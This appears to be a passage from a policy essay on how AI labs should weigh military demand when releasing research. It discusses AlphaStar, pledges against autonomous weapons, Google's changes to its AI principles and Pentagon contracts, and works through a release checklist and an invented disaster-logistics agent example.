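Another weakness is that the lab picks who gets early access, so testers may hesitate to publish unflattering results. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a Stanford report, proposed that a neutral "staged release board" make the choice. For a system with military uses, the board could include people who know how armed forces buy and test equipment, since few AI labs have that knowledge.

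### AlphaStar and the question of military use

In October 2019, as OpenAI was finishing its release, DeepMind published results for AlphaStar, a program that plays StarCraft II, a real-time strategy game about a science-fiction war. The program ranked in the top 0.15 percent of about 90,000 players in Europe, according to Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II*.

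An AI researcher used AlphaStar's StarCraft II result in The Conversation to warn about machines that plan wars as well as fight them. David Silver, one of the project's leaders, said DeepMind's policy was never to help develop military applications. According to Fortune (2019), he also argued that the game was too far from real war to have an immediate, direct military use. In Film Stories' *AlphaStar AI scores Grandmaster rank in StarCraft 2*, he said that suggesting a military use was like saying a chess program could lead to one.

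Silver was probably right that no army could use AlphaStar itself, which knew only the units and rules of one game. The chess comparison is less convincing, because chess and Go players can see the whole board, unlike StarCraft players, and Hsieh found that success in real-time strategy games encouraged American and Chinese work on war-gaming. Even if DeepMind refused to build such software, officers could still conclude that someone else should.

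### Promises not to build weapons

DeepMind's policy had been public since July 2018, when the Future of Life Institute (2018), a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, announced a pledge not to develop, make, trade or use lethal autonomous weapons, or to help others do so. More than 160 companies and organizations and 2,400 individuals had signed, including Google DeepMind, its chief executive Demis Hassabis, and Elon Musk.

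The Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018) doesn't mention publishing research and has no means of enforcement, so a signer could publish a method that every arms maker finds useful without breaking it. The pledge also allows a lot of military work. Tangermann, in *SpaceX Angling for Military Contract to Produce Drone Swarms*, contrasts Musk's signature with SpaceX and xAI's entry in the Pentagon's 2026 swarm contest. The contest is for software that carries out a human commander's intent, so whether the entry breaks the pledge depends on who would choose the drones' targets.

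In October 2022 six robot makers, including Boston Dynamics and the Chinese company Unitree, pledged not to arm their general-purpose robots. According to Axios' *Boston Dynamics pledges not to weaponize its robots* (2022), the pledge responded to growing public concern about people who had "visibly publicized their makeshift efforts to weaponize commercially available robots." The companies had good reason to worry about such footage, which can give other people the same idea and damage the makers' reputations. The companies also promised to review customers' plans for the robots, according to Sun's *The Hidden System Turning Chinese Tech Companies into Military Suppliers* (2026).

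Two years later, a Unitree robot carrying a rifle appeared in a joint exercise of Chinese and Cambodian forces, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025). Unitree may not have broken its promise, because an army can buy a robot from a dealer and mount a gun on it. But the case shows that a maker's pledge can do little to prevent military use once a capable machine is on general sale. In June 2026 the Pentagon added Unitree to its list of companies that aid China's military, according to WNYC's *Pentagon labels tech giant Alibaba and car maker BYD*.

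Unitree's success also shows how technical knowledge can spread. Martina reported for Reuters in August 2026 that the company had based its most successful robot dogs on innovations funded by the US military, citing a former defense technology official and three researchers from the project. American money therefore helped produce a $1,600 consumer robot, whose maker also supplied the type of machine that Chinese troops took on exercise.

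Google had made its own promise in 2018, under the heading "AI applications we will not pursue." The list included weapons, according to Bloomberg's *Google Removes Language on Weapons From Public AI Principles* (2025). Google deleted the passage in February 2025, along with a similar pledge about surveillance. In *Responsible AI*, Google explained that AI had become a general-purpose technology and that democracies should lead its development amid global competition. It said companies and governments that shared democratic values should work together to support national security, among other aims.

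The new principles replaced a ban with a case-by-case judgment of whether benefits substantially outweigh risks. Google said it would also consider whether a project needs custom research or relies on widely available technology. That distinction may explain its choices in 2026. Google left the swarm contest in February. Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026) reported that Google agreed in April to let the Pentagon use its AI for classified work. The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal* interpreted the two decisions as a distinction between selling general-purpose AI and building something specifically for the military. More than 580 employees had asked the company to refuse the classified work as well.

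A lab deciding what to publish can't assume that a general-purpose product will increase military demand less than a system built for a contest. ChatGPT was a general-purpose product, and it increased military demand more clearly than any contest system did.

A lab can examine in detail how criminals might use a model without considering what a defense ministry might order after reading about it. Google's February 2025 update to the safety framework for its most advanced models covered theft of model weights, misuse of dangerous capabilities, and AI that deliberately undermines human control. Google's summary of the changes does not mention how armed forces might respond to a published result. Its next annual report, Google (2026), concentrates on risks from AI agents and the most advanced models. Anthropic's restrictions on Claude Mythos Preview concerned hacking, not military demand.

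### Questions to ask before a release

Most releases need no special treatment, since even famous demonstrations have rarely led to quick military purchases. The following questions can help a lab find the exceptions.

1. **Who is the likely buyer?** The lab should look for published requirements, prize contests and procurement notices that describe something similar. If it finds one, demand already exists, and the release is more likely to affect when or from whom the military buys. If it finds none, a striking display could create a new demand.
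2. **Can the buyer adopt the system?** Software that runs on an ordinary computer is easy to adopt. A system that needs new vehicles, specialized training and a reliable radio network may take a decade, which leaves time for testing and public debate.
3. **What would the buyer learn that it does not know?** A ministry may already know that a task is possible but lack a method, or have several methods and no idea which one works. The lab should compare the release with what is already public, including work in other languages.
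4. **Does the format hide failures?** Outsiders should be able to learn how many attempts the lab made, which conditions it controlled, and how much people helped.
5. **Is there a less theatrical format?** If a technical report would serve scientists and lawmakers as well as a televised contest, the contest mainly adds publicity.

A release deserves serious caution if a buyer could adopt the system quickly, would learn something important from the release, and could easily overestimate what the system can do.

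### An invented example in four formats

Suppose a lab trains an agent to steer 200 simulated trucks and small aircraft that deliver supplies after an earthquake. Each vehicle has a 99.5 percent chance of arriving, so the agent loses one per run on average. But when the vehicles repeatedly lose radio contact for a minute at a time, only 40 percent of the supplies arrive. The lab wants to study coordination and has no military customers.

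Likely buyers have already sought software for this kind of job, through the Pentagon's orchestrator contest and at least one Chinese procurement request. Defense One (2026) described the contest as a sign that the US military was looking beyond buying robots in bulk and toward controlling mixed groups of them from different makers. Because these buyers already know what they want, they would learn little from news that somebody is working on it. They would learn more from evidence that one program can manage 200 vehicles, and the most from a description of how it does so.

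Adoption would be harder, because the agent has learned to steer simulated vehicles whose positions it always knows, and an army would have to retrain it for real ones. Commanders would also need a way to give it orders. Breaking Defense noted that AI still handled speech less well than text, and battlefield noise would make spoken orders harder to recognize.

The lab could hold a live contest between the agent and experienced human dispatchers in front of an online audience. All 200 vehicles would arrive in only 37 percent of runs (0.995²⁰⁰), so viewers would probably see the agent lose at least one vehicle. But if the rules guaranteed perfect radio contact, viewers would never see how the agent handles radio failures, its worst weakness. Officers would remember that a machine had beaten people at directing a fleet. The lab could make the event more informative by adding a round with radio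 failures and announcing in advance that it would publish every score.

If the lab filmed five attempts, it would have a 90 percent chance of recording at least one perfect run. A video of that run would attract as much attention as the contest but would be worse evidence. Showing a run picked at random, with the average losses and the radio results on screen, would remove most of the deception. It would also make the video less exciting, so the lab's publicity staff might object.

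A careful paper would report the 40 percent result prominently, and a buyer who read it would have less reason to rush. But a rival's engineers would also learn from it which problem to solve next. The lab could reduce this risk by publishing the results and an outline of the method and withholding the training code. Other scientists would then be unable to check the work fully unless the lab gave some of them private access to the code.

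Publishing the agent's weights would let anyone look for failures the lab had missed. It would also help an army that owns drones but can't afford to train such an agent, though only to a limited extent at first, because the agent expects data in the simulator's format. If the lab released the simulator too, the army could adapt the agent to its own vehicles, and the lab could not withdraw the weights or the simulator.

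The lab's best first step with this agent is to publish the paper and give independent testers access to the code for perhaps six months. It could show relief agencies the system in person, including radio failures, and offer legislators the same briefing. It should release the weights later if the testers find little military value or if an equally good system is already public. If lawmakers were about to vote on fleet-control software with only a contractor's promotional clips as evidence, an honest live contest might be justified despite the attention it would attract.

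### Poor predictions and convenient restraint

A serious objection to this approach is that labs are bad at predicting how others will use their work. OpenAI feared widespread misuse of GPT-2 that did not appear, and Silver saw no immediate military use in a type of game that soon inspired military research. DARPA understands armed forces far better than any AI lab does, but the races it held to get driverless vehicles to the Army also helped create robotaxis.

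The questions are still useful because most of them concern present facts that a lab can check, such as whether a ministry has issued a request or owns suitable vehicles. When the lab has to guess, it can record the guess, compare it with events a year later, and share the result with other labs. Uncertainty is also a reason to prefer precautions that the lab can reverse. A six-month delay does limited harm if the fear proves groundless, but permanent secrecy could deprive defenders and voters of information they need.

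A company that calls its system too dangerous to release is also advertising its power to generals and investors. It can avoid some of this by withholding the system quietly and telling outsiders only what they need to know. Google left the swarm contest quietly, and its exit became public more than two months later, through Bloomberg. But the exit did not remove the technology from the market, since other companies were still competing, as Bloomberg's *SpaceX to Compete in Pentagon Contest for Autonomous Drone Tech* (2026) had already reported.

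Quiet restraint is harder to distinguish from ordinary secrecy. A lab may cite safety when it wants to hide poor results, protect a trade secret, or sell the system privately. Outsiders can judge the claim by what else the lab does. If it withholds a fleet-control agent from the public but licenses it to a defense ministry, it has kept the evidence from critics and rivals while supplying the buyer whose haste was the concern. The claim is more believable if the lab also declines military sales for as long as it withholds the system from the public, and lets independent testers publish their findings, including unfavorable ones.
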